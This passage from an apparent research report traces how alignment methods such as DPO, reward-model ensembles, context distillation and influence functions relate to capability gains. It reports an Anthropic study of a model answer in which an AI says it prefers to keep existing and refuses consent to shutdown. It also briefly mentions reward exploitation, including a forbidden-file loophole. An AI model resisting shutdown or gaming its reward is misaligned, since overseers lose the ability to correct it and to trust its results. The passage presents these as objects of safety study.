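Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Afterwards, with β = 0.1, the difference between the implied rewards is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14. The loss is then −log σ(0.14), or about 0.63. With β = 1, the same change in the model would have reduced the loss to 0.22, leaving much less loss to remove by changing the model further. A high β therefore keeps the model close to where it started, as in the original objective.

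The loss can be just as low when training makes the model less likely to give the preferred answer, a flaw that became important for reasoning. If training had instead lowered both probabilities, A from 0.02 to 0.01 and B from 0.04 to 0.005, the ratios would be 0.5 and 0.125. Their logarithms would differ by the same amount as before, so the loss would again be about 0.63.

### What Rafailov and colleagues tested

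All three of the language models in the main experiments were small and open.

| Task | Model | Result for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing film reviews in a positive tone | GPT-2 large | More reward than PPO for the same amount of drift |
| Summarising Reddit posts | GPT-J | Beat human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO |
| Answering single requests | Pythia-2.8B | About as good as choosing the best of 128 answers with a reward model, or better |

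GPT-4 judged the summaries and the answers to requests. In a separate comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO's summaries of news articles, a kind of text it had not trained on, beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, while PPO's won 26%.

The comparison on requests is less convincing. It used data that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless, but the only PPO model available for that data did no better than the base Pythia model. Rafailov and colleagues therefore used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. Best-of-128 is impractical in a product because it generates 128 answers to every question, so matching it was still a useful gain in efficiency.

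Safety was only part of the stated purpose. Rafailov and colleagues wanted precise control over a model's behaviour, which they considered crucial to AI systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable". Their more specific motive was the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning to large language models. They presented DPO as a simpler and less computationally demanding way to do the preference training developers were already doing, and concluded that it would make such training accessible to more people. They had tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left much larger ones to later work.

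### From GPT-J to Llama 3

Meta published the results of such a test fourteen months later. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta applied DPO with β = 0.1 after supervised fine-tuning. It relied mainly on the newest preference data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds, and left special formatting tokens out of the loss to stabilise training. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, almost 70 times as many as GPT-J, and was close to the frontier in mid-2024.

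*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, adds that Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation at large scale and performed better. This is the most direct evidence that DPO saved a leading developer money, though the review gives no figure.

Meta still trained a reward model for Llama 3 and used it to select the best of several generated answers for supervised fine-tuning. Errors in that reward model could therefore have influenced Llama 3, although the DPO stage did not train against its scores.

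DPO thus clearly spread from small open models to a model near the frontier, but it probably made less difference than this suggests. The formula in the first step of its derivation came from earlier work, and Coste and colleagues list five other alternatives to PPO from 2023. Meta could also have used PPO, though apparently with more compute and somewhat worse results. Without DPO, another method simpler than PPO would probably have reached large models within a year or so, though it might not have worked as well.

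### Preference pairs for reasoning

Early work on repeated rounds of preference optimisation improved general instruction-following but did little for reasoning, and sometimes harmed it. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University found a way to improve reasoning with this approach. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is open but not small, and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K.

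In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every problem. A program checked the final answers against the known ones, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round without any new human judgements. The next round started from the newly trained model and used fresh solutions.

Pang and colleagues also changed the loss to prevent the flaw in the invented example above. With |A| for the length of the preferred solution in tokens, they used

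loss = DPO loss − α·log π(A)/|A|

with α set to 1 for GSM8K. The added term rises whenever the preferred solution becomes less likely, so the model can't reduce the total loss as easily by making both solutions improbable. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 55.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human solutions | 63.5% |
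| Ordinary DPO, first-round pairs | 61.8% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% |
| Two rounds | 78.0% |
| Three rounds | 81.1% |
| Four rounds | 81.6% |

The first-round pairs were the same with and without the added term, so the term alone raised accuracy by about 11 points. During ordinary DPO, the probability of the correct solutions fell. Fresh solutions also helped, since a single round with twice as many pairs gave 74.8%, less than two ordinary rounds. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

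Part of the 26-point gain on GSM8K came from greater consistency. When each model answered every problem 32 times and only its most common answer counted, the original model scored 70.7% and the trained model scored 88.7%, a smaller gain of 18 points.

This was openly capability research, so it is at most an indirect spillover from DPO. It also affected practice at Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites Pang and colleagues for a further adjustment that stops the preferred answers from becoming less likely.

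### Preference training after checkable rewards

Pang's program could already check whether an answer was right, so a developer could skip the pairs and use the result of that check as a reward in reinforcement learning. This became the dominant approach to training for reasoning after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, with no DPO stage in between. Its developers avoided a learned reward model because errors in its scores could drown out the useful signal. They used a variant of GRPO, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem.

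DPO remains useful where a developer has preference pairs but no exact checker, or can't afford long reinforcement learning runs. For example, *LegalDrill* (2026) uses repeated rounds of DPO to teach small models legal reasoning. Tone, clarity and many other qualities that matter in a product also can't be checked by a program. DPO's main contribution to frontier reasoning may have been brief, but it is hard to know how many closed developers still use it for other purposes.

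Removing the reward model doesn't end exploitation either. *AIPO* (2024) found that repeated preference optimisation on synthetic data improved performance but kept making answers longer, until the extra length began to hurt performance. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss by writing more. Checkable rewards leave other loopholes, such as the forbidden file in Goodfire's number game.

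### Ensembles of small reward models

Another response to exploitation is to keep reward models but use several instead of one. Coste and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge and University College London, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of their output layers and the order of the examples. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model may get an ordinary score from the others.

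They compared three ways of combining the scores. The simplest takes the average. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose that four of five models give answer A a score of 3, while the fifth has a blind spot and gives it 8. All five give answer B 3.5. With λ = 0.5, the three methods produce these rewards:

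| | Average | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (3, 3, 3, 3, 8) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer B (3.5 from each) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The average still favours A because of the one faulty score, while the other two methods favour B.

Coste and colleagues used Gao's gold-model setup with open models and data. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated the answers, and an open 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. The other reward models, built from Pythia, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. To imitate disagreement among people, the researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels reversed.

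When the 44-million-parameter reward models were used to choose the best of many answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimisation showed no overoptimisation, but simple averaging did when the labels were noisy. However, these gains come from choosing among up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, which is more than any product would generate. A single reward model has more chances to go wrong when it has more answers to choose from.

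With PPO, which is closer to how developers train models, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small drift penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited how much the language model learned and made its answers worse. An ensemble therefore lets the model learn more before the reward becomes misleading. The methods still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the language model.

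These are gains in answer quality as judged by another model, and the largest language model in the study was far smaller than frontier models. Running five reward models also takes about five times as much compute as running one of the same size. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute needed by putting three small output layers on one shared model. In tests on Meta's open OPT models, this did about as well as three complete reward models.

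### Averaging the weights at Google

Ramé and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, avoided the extra running cost differently. They trained several reward models and averaged their weights into one. If φ₁ to φ_M are the weights of M reward models, the combined model is simply

φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M)/M

Averaging the weights of several neural networks normally produces one that works badly, because two networks can compute the same thing with entirely different weights. It works here because all the reward models start from the same pretrained model and their weights stay close to that model's.

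The averaged model performs much like an ensemble but is less influenced by features that only a few of the reward models learned. Ramé and colleagues explain why with a simplified two-layer model. If a fraction p of the reward models learn a feature, an ordinary ensemble scales that feature's influence by p, while averaging the models' weights scales it by p². A feature that all of them learned keeps its full influence. One that only a fifth learned, perhaps because of some mislabelled examples, drops to 0.04 of its full influence instead of 0.2. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, the weight-averaged model memorised the wrong ones less than the ensemble did.

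In the main test, a language model learned to summarise Reddit posts by reinforcement learning. The version trained with the average of six reward models beat the version trained with the best single one in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten reward models delayed the collapse in quality but didn't raise peak quality. The same large Google model labelled the training data and judged the comparisons, so people might not prefer the summaries as often. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the reward models share, such as a bias towards long summaries.

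Little of Google's technique came from work on open models. The reward models and the trained summariser were versions of PaLM, which Google never released, though one test used the reward models to choose among summaries written by T5, an open model. The idea of averaging weights came from research on image classifiers, some of it Ramé's own, and the idea of combining reward models came from a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues cite Coste's group for more recent evidence that ensembles reduce exploitation of the reward model, and they use ordinary ensembles as a baseline. The Coste study, which used open models, therefore strengthened the case for combining reward models but didn't supply Google's technique.

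### Averaged reward models in Gemma

Google's Gemma reports show when reward-model averaging entered a published training recipe. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a reward model about ten times as large as the model being trained. Google averaged the language models from different training runs, citing Ramé, but the report's account of post-training doesn't mention averaging reward models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists averaged reward models trained on human feedback among its rewards, alongside rewards based on running code and on known answers to mathematics problems.

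The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model scored 89.0% on MATH and had a preliminary rating of 1338 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models. Gemma 2 scored 55.6% and 1220. The Gemma 3 Technical Report credits the new post-training recipe as a whole for much of the improvement. That recipe also included imitation of a larger model and rewards for answers that can be checked, which are more likely than averaging to explain the gain in mathematics. The report's ablations concentrate on architecture and vision, so they don't show how much averaging contributed.

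Gemma 3 was not a frontier model either. It ranked joint ninth on Chatbot Arena, which was remarkable for its size, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro beat it on every test where the report compares them. Google designed the Gemma models together with Gemini, so the larger models may well use averaged reward models too, but this is a guess. Six of the seven people behind WARM later became core contributors to Gemma 4, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026). The method's inventors were evidently close to Google's production models, but this doesn't establish that Gemma 4 uses it.

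### Whether these are safety methods

There is a reasonable case for the label. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda from 2016, included reward exploitation among its problems. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, also worked on the 2017 paper that popularised reward models trained on human preferences. An AI system pursuing a flawed measure of what people want is close to the central worry of alignment research, and the work of Coste's and Ramé's groups makes this less likely.

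But researchers outside safety can also have reasons to build a method that addresses a safety problem. Coste and colleagues justified ensembles mainly by better performance and less overoptimisation. Ramé and colleagues named safe deployment as a goal, but also wanted better outputs without using more computing resources at run time. Rafailov and colleagues valued their method mainly for its simplicity. All three groups intended to get better answers, so the word "spillover" fits badly because it suggests a side benefit of work done for another purpose.

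Whether these methods count as spillover from safety work depends on what is called a safety method. If all alignment techniques qualify, DPO is one of the strongest cases, since it was developed on small open models and later used to train Llama 3, with a reported saving in computation. Judged by its inventors' stated purpose, it is mostly an improvement in training efficiency and hardly counts. Weight averaging has a better claim because Ramé and colleagues gave safety as an explicit motive, but it began inside Google, and no one has published its separate effect on Gemma 3. The reward-model ensembles built on Pythia are the closest to safety research on small open models, but their only documented influence on a major developer is a citation.

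These methods belong in a separate group for work that served both safety and capability from the start. They are good evidence that techniques tested on small open models can work on much larger ones, but weaker evidence that safety research made frontier models more capable, since developers who wanted a better chatbot had strong reasons to solve the same problems.

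## Distillation of reasoning

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to pass reasoning ability from large models to small ones and, more recently, to combine several specialist models into one. Safety researchers at Anthropic introduced a variant in 2021, and other researchers have since used it to raise mathematics scores. But the kind of distillation that developers of very large models report using came mainly from research on making models smaller, so there is little evidence that safety research on distillation made those models more capable. The influence of capability research on safety research is easier to document, because safety researchers now routinely study reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled for capability.

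### Who writes the text

In ordinary distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible output. With language models, developers often just train the student on answers the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek did for its distilled models. According to *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026), the drawback is that the student practises continuing the teacher's text but later has to continue its own. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never have made, its training hasn't prepared it to recover.

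On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch. The student writes the answer, and the teacher scores every token of it, as *Latent-MOPD* (2026) puts it. With π for the student's probabilities, τ for the teacher's and s for the text so far, training usually minimises a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence at each position:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(y|s) · log(π(y|s)/τ(y|s))

The sum runs over every possible next token y, and the divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. Suppose the text so far is "17 × 3 =" and only two tokens can follow.

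| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.59 |
| 41 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 |

The divergence is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.51. Training can also use only the token the student wrote, with that token's value in the last column as the reward, which makes "51" more likely and "41" less likely. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

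Swapping π and τ in the formula gives the forward divergence, which is more common in ordinary distillation. It penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might generate, which can lead a small student to spread its probabilities too widely. The reverse divergence mainly penalises the student for generating tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. It also gives much more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning on final answers, where one reward may cover thousands of tokens.

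### Anthropic's context distillation

The safety contribution comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wanted a general assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and started with a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, in which an assistant behaves well. The prompt improved the models' scores on tests of these qualities, but it took up room in the context window and used extra memory and computation every time a model ran.

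Context distillation trains the model to behave as if the prompt were present. The teacher is the original model with the prompt C, and the student starts as the same model without it. With p₀ for the original model, p for the student and X for passages from a large body of ordinary text, the loss is

loss = D(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X))

Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have a different effect. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list that counts from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list learns to predict more lists like it.

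The distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. People preferred the prompted versions about 53% of the time. Both methods slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting words. On programming tests, the prompt made the small models worse but noticeably improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. This was a capability gain from a safety prompt, but Askell and colleagues measured it with the prompt in place, not after distillation.

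Anthropic trained the models itself, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and did not make them public. Context distillation is therefore a safety method whose inventors intended its efficiency benefit, but it didn't come from work on open models.

### Capability gains from context distillation

Other groups later used open models and replaced the well-behaved assistant with material meant to improve performance. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, cites Askell's group for the basic method and combines it with on-policy training. A model solves problems and writes down general lessons from its solutions, without being told which were correct. The researchers collect these lessons into a long prompt for the teacher. The student answers new problems without the lessons, and the teacher scores each token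 of the answers with the lessons in its prompt.

The table shows percentage accuracy with the collection of lessons that had worked best on a separate set of problems. Frozen Lake is a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle.

| | Mathematics (Qwen3-8B) | Frozen Lake (Qwen3-1.7B) | Sokoban (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.0 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
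| Lessons in the prompt | 79.0 | 31.4 | 48.4 |
| Ordinary context distillation | 79.5 | 35.2 | 51.6 |
| On-policy context distillation | 80.9 | 38.3 | 53.9 |

The lessons alone account for most of the improvement. Distillation adds a little more and makes the gain permanent, so the model no longer has to read up to 16,384 tokens of lessons before each mathematics problem. Ordinary context distillation, the version closest to Anthropic's, gains 4.5 of the 5.9 points in mathematics. The on-policy version still reaches 79.7% with lessons chosen at random.

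A teacher's context can be much simpler than this. A method called CRISP applies Anthropic's idea with a different prompt. According to *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026), it gives the teacher only an instruction to be concise, and trains the student to write shorter reasoning without needing any correct answers.

What the student learns is less clear. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on competition mathematics after giving the teacher solutions to the wrong problems. Accuracy still rose substantially, in some settings more than with the correct solutions. Some of the gain may therefore come from the training process rather than the content of the prompt, much as random rewards can improve reasoning.

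Context distillation is still the best candidate for spillover here, because it has a named safety source, a measured gain and an explicit citation. But the student models in Ye's experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues also list four studies from about the same time in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see extra information, such as a correct solution. Training a model to do without a helpful prompt is a fairly obvious use of distillation, and even without Anthropic's paper, someone would probably have proposed it within a year or two.

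### Many teachers for one large model

Developers of large models have adopted on-policy distillation without the special prompt. NVIDIA used it as the last stage of training for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Reinforcement learning on many areas at once had left too few examples of each one in a batch, so NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers, including ones for coding, search and office work. The student then wrote answers in every area, and the matching specialist scored each token.

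NVIDIA did this twice. After the first round, it trained new specialists from the improved student, then distilled them and some of the earlier ones into the final model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists a specialist teacher for safety in agentic tasks, so the method can transfer safety training as well as capability. For areas that no specialist covered, an earlier version of the student served as the teacher.

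Other developers do much the same. *MOPD* (2026) describes the method's use in MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also cites a 2026 report from DeepSeek.

Very little of this traces back to safety research. *Branch and Consolidate* credits Hinton's 2015 paper for ordinary distillation and papers by Agarwal, Gu and their colleagues for the on-policy version. Those researchers wanted small models to imitate large ones more accurately. NVIDIA's report credits its algorithm to recent work on on-policy distillation, not to Anthropic's paper. Developers would have had everything they needed for this stage even if Anthropic had never published context distillation.

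### DeepSeek's models as research subjects

DeepSeek built its distilled Qwen and Llama models for capability, but they also let safety researchers study long chains of thought with little compute. Much of the work on steering and stopping reasoning models used them. The low recovery figure in the steering experiments suggests that distillation may have given these models behaviour that their base models lacked, so findings about them may not apply to models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

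In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version to find out which sentences in a chain of thought matter most. They hoped this would help people debug reasoning failures and make models more reliable. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

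For each sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They then compared the final answers in the two sets and treated the sentence as important if the answers differed a lot. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than calculations or recalled facts.

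One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. A sentence in the model's reasoning that proposes another way to count could therefore affect the final answer more than any arithmetic step.

An older measure gives a different ranking. When researchers interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer immediately, calculations seem the most important. But an earlier sentence that set the plan may have already made a calculation inevitable, and the forced answer misses that sentence's influence.

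Resampling takes 100 continuations at every sentence, or more than 14,000 for an average solution, which is far too many to use in training. Bogdan and colleagues also found a sign of importance that takes less compute to measure. Certain attention heads, which they call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences, and these also tend to be plans, doubts and checks. Switching off receiver heads reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads. But the attention a sentence received correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences (0.22 on average), so attention is only a rough guide to importance.

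### From thought anchors to training

Within three months, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had turned this sign into a training method, AttnRL, which they describe in *Attention as a Compass*. They name Bogdan and colleagues' work as one of two motivations. AttnRL builds on TreeRL, a form of reinforcement learning that returns to selected points in a solution and has the model continue from each one several times. Comparing the results shows which steps helped. TreeRL returns to points where the model was uncertain about the next token, whereas AttnRL returns to early steps that later steps attend to strongly.

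They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which initially averaged 49.7% on six mathematics tests. GRPO, the ordinary method without branching, was the main baseline.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Training time relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.0% | 1.00 |
| TreeRL | 55.1% | 1.25 |
| TreeRL with a faster pipeline | 55.3% | 1.15 |
| AttnRL | 57.2% | 1.16 |

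AttnRL needed 500 training steps where the others took 800, but it took 16% longer than GRPO overall because its steps were slower. It was faster than TreeRL, but that may be entirely due to its faster pipeline, which has nothing to do with attention. Using attention scores to choose the branching points did improve accuracy, adding 1.2 points to TreeRL's average. The rest of AttnRL's lead came mainly from better selection of problems. On the 7-billion-parameter model, AttnRL reached 68.7%, compared with 66.3% for GRPO.

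In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba increased the training signal by half on tokens that later text attends to and on the tokens that introduce them. This needs only one extra pass through the model for each answer. On a number puzzle, Qwen3-4B reached 63.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 52.6% with GRPO. Average scores on mathematics tests rose by 2.1 to 3.8 points across the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Strengthening the signal on random tokens improved the puzzle score by only 2.4 points and changed the mathematics averages by at most 0.2, so the choice of tokens mattered.

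Li and colleagues drew less on safety research. They cite *Thought Anchors* but chose their attention heads by a different rule, based on how far back each head attends. They found that the two approaches pick out many of the same places, with peaks coinciding 61% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. This supports Bogdan's finding but also suggests that another group could have discovered the pattern independently.

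The largest reduction in tokens comes from a method with no clear link to *Thought Anchors*. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that focus on the essential steps while the model writes its final answer, and used them during reinforcement learning to discourage redundant steps. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model then wrote 61% fewer tokens on six mathematics tests, and its average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.8%. But reinforcement learning with a simple length penalty reached 62.2% with about half the original tokens. The attention signal reduced tokens by a further 23% compared with that, with accuracy 0.4 points lower. Nie and colleagues present the heads as their own discovery, and their resemblance to receiver heads doesn't establish that one finding led to the other.

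*Thought Anchors* therefore contributed to at least one better training method, which is a modest spillover. These results all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, Baidu and Kuaishou, so production teams could easily learn of the methods, but no developer has reported using them in a frontier model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the same finding to make distillation harder. It describes altering the anchor sentences in a model's published reasoning so that a competitor's student model learns less from it, while the final answer stays largely the same.

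### When safety training makes reasoning worse

Safety work can also reduce capability. Askell and colleagues looked for this "alignment tax" in 2021 and found little of it in large models, but the loss can be much larger in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model based on Qwen, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One set, SafeChain, contained long reasoning about harmful requests. The other, DirectRefusal, contained a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. They tested reasoning on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

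| Safety training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model to reason about safety, using SafeChain data, lowered its average accuracy by about 7 points, and training it to refuse briefly lowered it by 31. The brief-refusal training left it less accurate than the original Qwen model had been before any reasoning training (40.8%). The SafeChain average is imprecise because one of the three tests has only 30 problems, but accuracy fell on all three. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests.

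DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost only 1 point on the science test after SafeChain training. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because another DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the distilled model's own output. However, its rate of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by having a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rewrite safety examples in its own words before training on them. Average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before safety training. After training on a dataset of careful reasoning about safety policies, it fell to 40.7% with the original text and 44.1% with the rewritten text. After training on brief refusals, it fell to 18.5% with the original text and 48.7% with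 the rewritten text. The models remained about as safe on most tests, but none fully recovered its original reasoning score.

Developers of large models have run into a similar problem with distillation. In *MOPD*'s experiments, replacing a mathematics teacher descended from the student's own model with a stronger, unrelated one made training unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps. In both cases, training worked better on material close to what the model already produced. But a safety method that avoids a loss of reasoning only preserves ability the model already had, so it doesn't count as spillover. *SAVeR²* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to avoid the tax, defines the tax as a drop from the model's score before safety training.

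These experiments probably exaggerate how much safety training would weaken reasoning in frontier models, because they add it at the end with no reasoning problems mixed in. NVIDIA trained Nemotron on safety alongside mathematics, code and other subjects, both in reinforcement learning and in the final distillation.

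## Data attribution and the choice of training data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Developers can use it to change the examples that led to an unwanted behaviour, whereas safety training usually tries to change the model after it has learned the behaviour. Safety researchers have used data attribution to study why a model might object to being shut down and to make small models less toxic. The same calculation can find the examples that most improve a model's test scores. Two academic groups used it to train models of about a billion parameters to a given standard with roughly half the usual computation. It is less certain that these savings would hold up in a fair comparison with ways of choosing data that need less computation, or that safety research contributed much to them.

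### Estimating the effect of one document

Data attribution estimates how a model would behave if one document had been missing from its training data or had counted for more. A developer could retrain the model without the document, but doing this for every document in a large collection would be too expensive. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted influence functions, a statistical method for estimating such effects without retraining, to neural networks.

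Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. If the weight of one training example z then rises very slightly, the loss on a test example changes at the rate

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

with these terms:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which shows how that loss responds to each parameter.
- ∇L(test) is the same thing for the test example.
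- H, called the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change.
- H⁻¹ is its inverse. It makes the estimated movement small for parameters that the rest of the training data holds firmly in place.

Removing an example amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

Influence is easy to calculate for a model with a single parameter θ. Suppose the model is fitted to ten numbers, and its loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the average of the ten numbers, say 5. One of them is 14, and the test number is 3. The gradients are 5 − 14 = −9 for the training number and 5 − 3 = 2 for the test number, and the curvature is 1. The influence is therefore −(2 × 1 × −9) = 18, and removing the 14, one of ten training numbers, should change the test loss by −18/10 = −1.8. When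 we remove it, the average of the other nine numbers is 4, and the test loss falls from 2 to 0.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate has the right sign but is somewhat too large, because the method assumes a very small change to the data and we removed a tenth of it.

With more parameters, the curvature can decide which example matters most. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 1), document A has the gradient (2, 0) and document B has (0, 1). If we ignore curvature and score each document by the dot product of its gradient with the test gradient, A scores 2 and B scores 1. Now suppose the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. Dividing each product by the curvature along its parameter gives A a score of 2/4 = 0.5 and B a score of 1/0.5 = 2, so B matters four times as much as A.

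Koh and Liang tested the method on images of handwritten digits. For a simple classifier, the predicted effect of removing each of the 500 most influential images closely matched the result of retraining without that image. They wanted to explain predictions, debug models and find errors in datasets, which are general machine learning aims and not specific to AI safety.

### Avoiding the full curvature matrix

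The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. A language model with a billion parameters is small by current standards, but its Hessian has a billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the matrix by computing its product with one vector at a time, which takes about as much computation as a gradient, and repeating this until the result converged. For a large model, this can take thousands of repetitions.

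Later methods save computation by approximating the curvature. One, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace a single matrix of a trillion.

Other methods compress the gradients. Multiplying a gradient by a suitable random matrix shortens it to a few thousand numbers, and similar gradients usually remain similar. A researcher can then store one short vector for every training example and compare it with many test examples. The methods that need the least compute also leave out the curvature and measure only how similar the training and test gradients are, so they would wrongly rank A above B in the two-parameter example.

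### Tracing a wish to keep running

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier use had been on image models with 300 million. Anthropic conducted the study on its own models, with the stated purpose of understanding and reducing risks.

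One of its examples was an answer in which an AI assistant says it would prefer to go on existing and does not consent to being shut down. A safety researcher would want to know whether the model is repeating text from its training data. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages merely shared short strings of words with the answer. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. These two passages share few words with the answer but have the same theme of wanting to go on existing.

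Larger models generally drew on more abstract similarities of this kind. Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that models do not typically answer by reciting a few memorised texts. One surprising weakness, Grosse and colleagues found, was that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the test example. The study examined how models generalise and did not use its findings to choose training data or improve a model.

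### Making small models less toxic

Juhan Bae, one of the lead researchers on the Anthropic study, later helped apply the method to toxic language in *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025). The team's first approach was to train Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, use EK-FAC to find the documents that most encouraged toxic completions, delete them and retrain the model from scratch.

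This worked badly. Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33%, but perplexity got 21% worse and accuracy on Lambada, the word-prediction test, fell by 13%. High-scoring documents often contained many ordinary words and punctuation marks unrelated to toxicity. A single score for a long document can also hide one toxic sentence among many harmless ones.

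Their improved method, IF-Guide, scores individual tokens:

1. It computes each token's influence on toxic completions and subtracts its influence on harmless ones, so that words common to both lose most of their score.
2. It marks the top 1% of tokens as suspect and starts with the documents where suspect tokens are most concentrated.
3. It selects those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training text.
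4. During training, the model learns to predict the other tokens as usual but pays a penalty for giving the selected ones a high probability.

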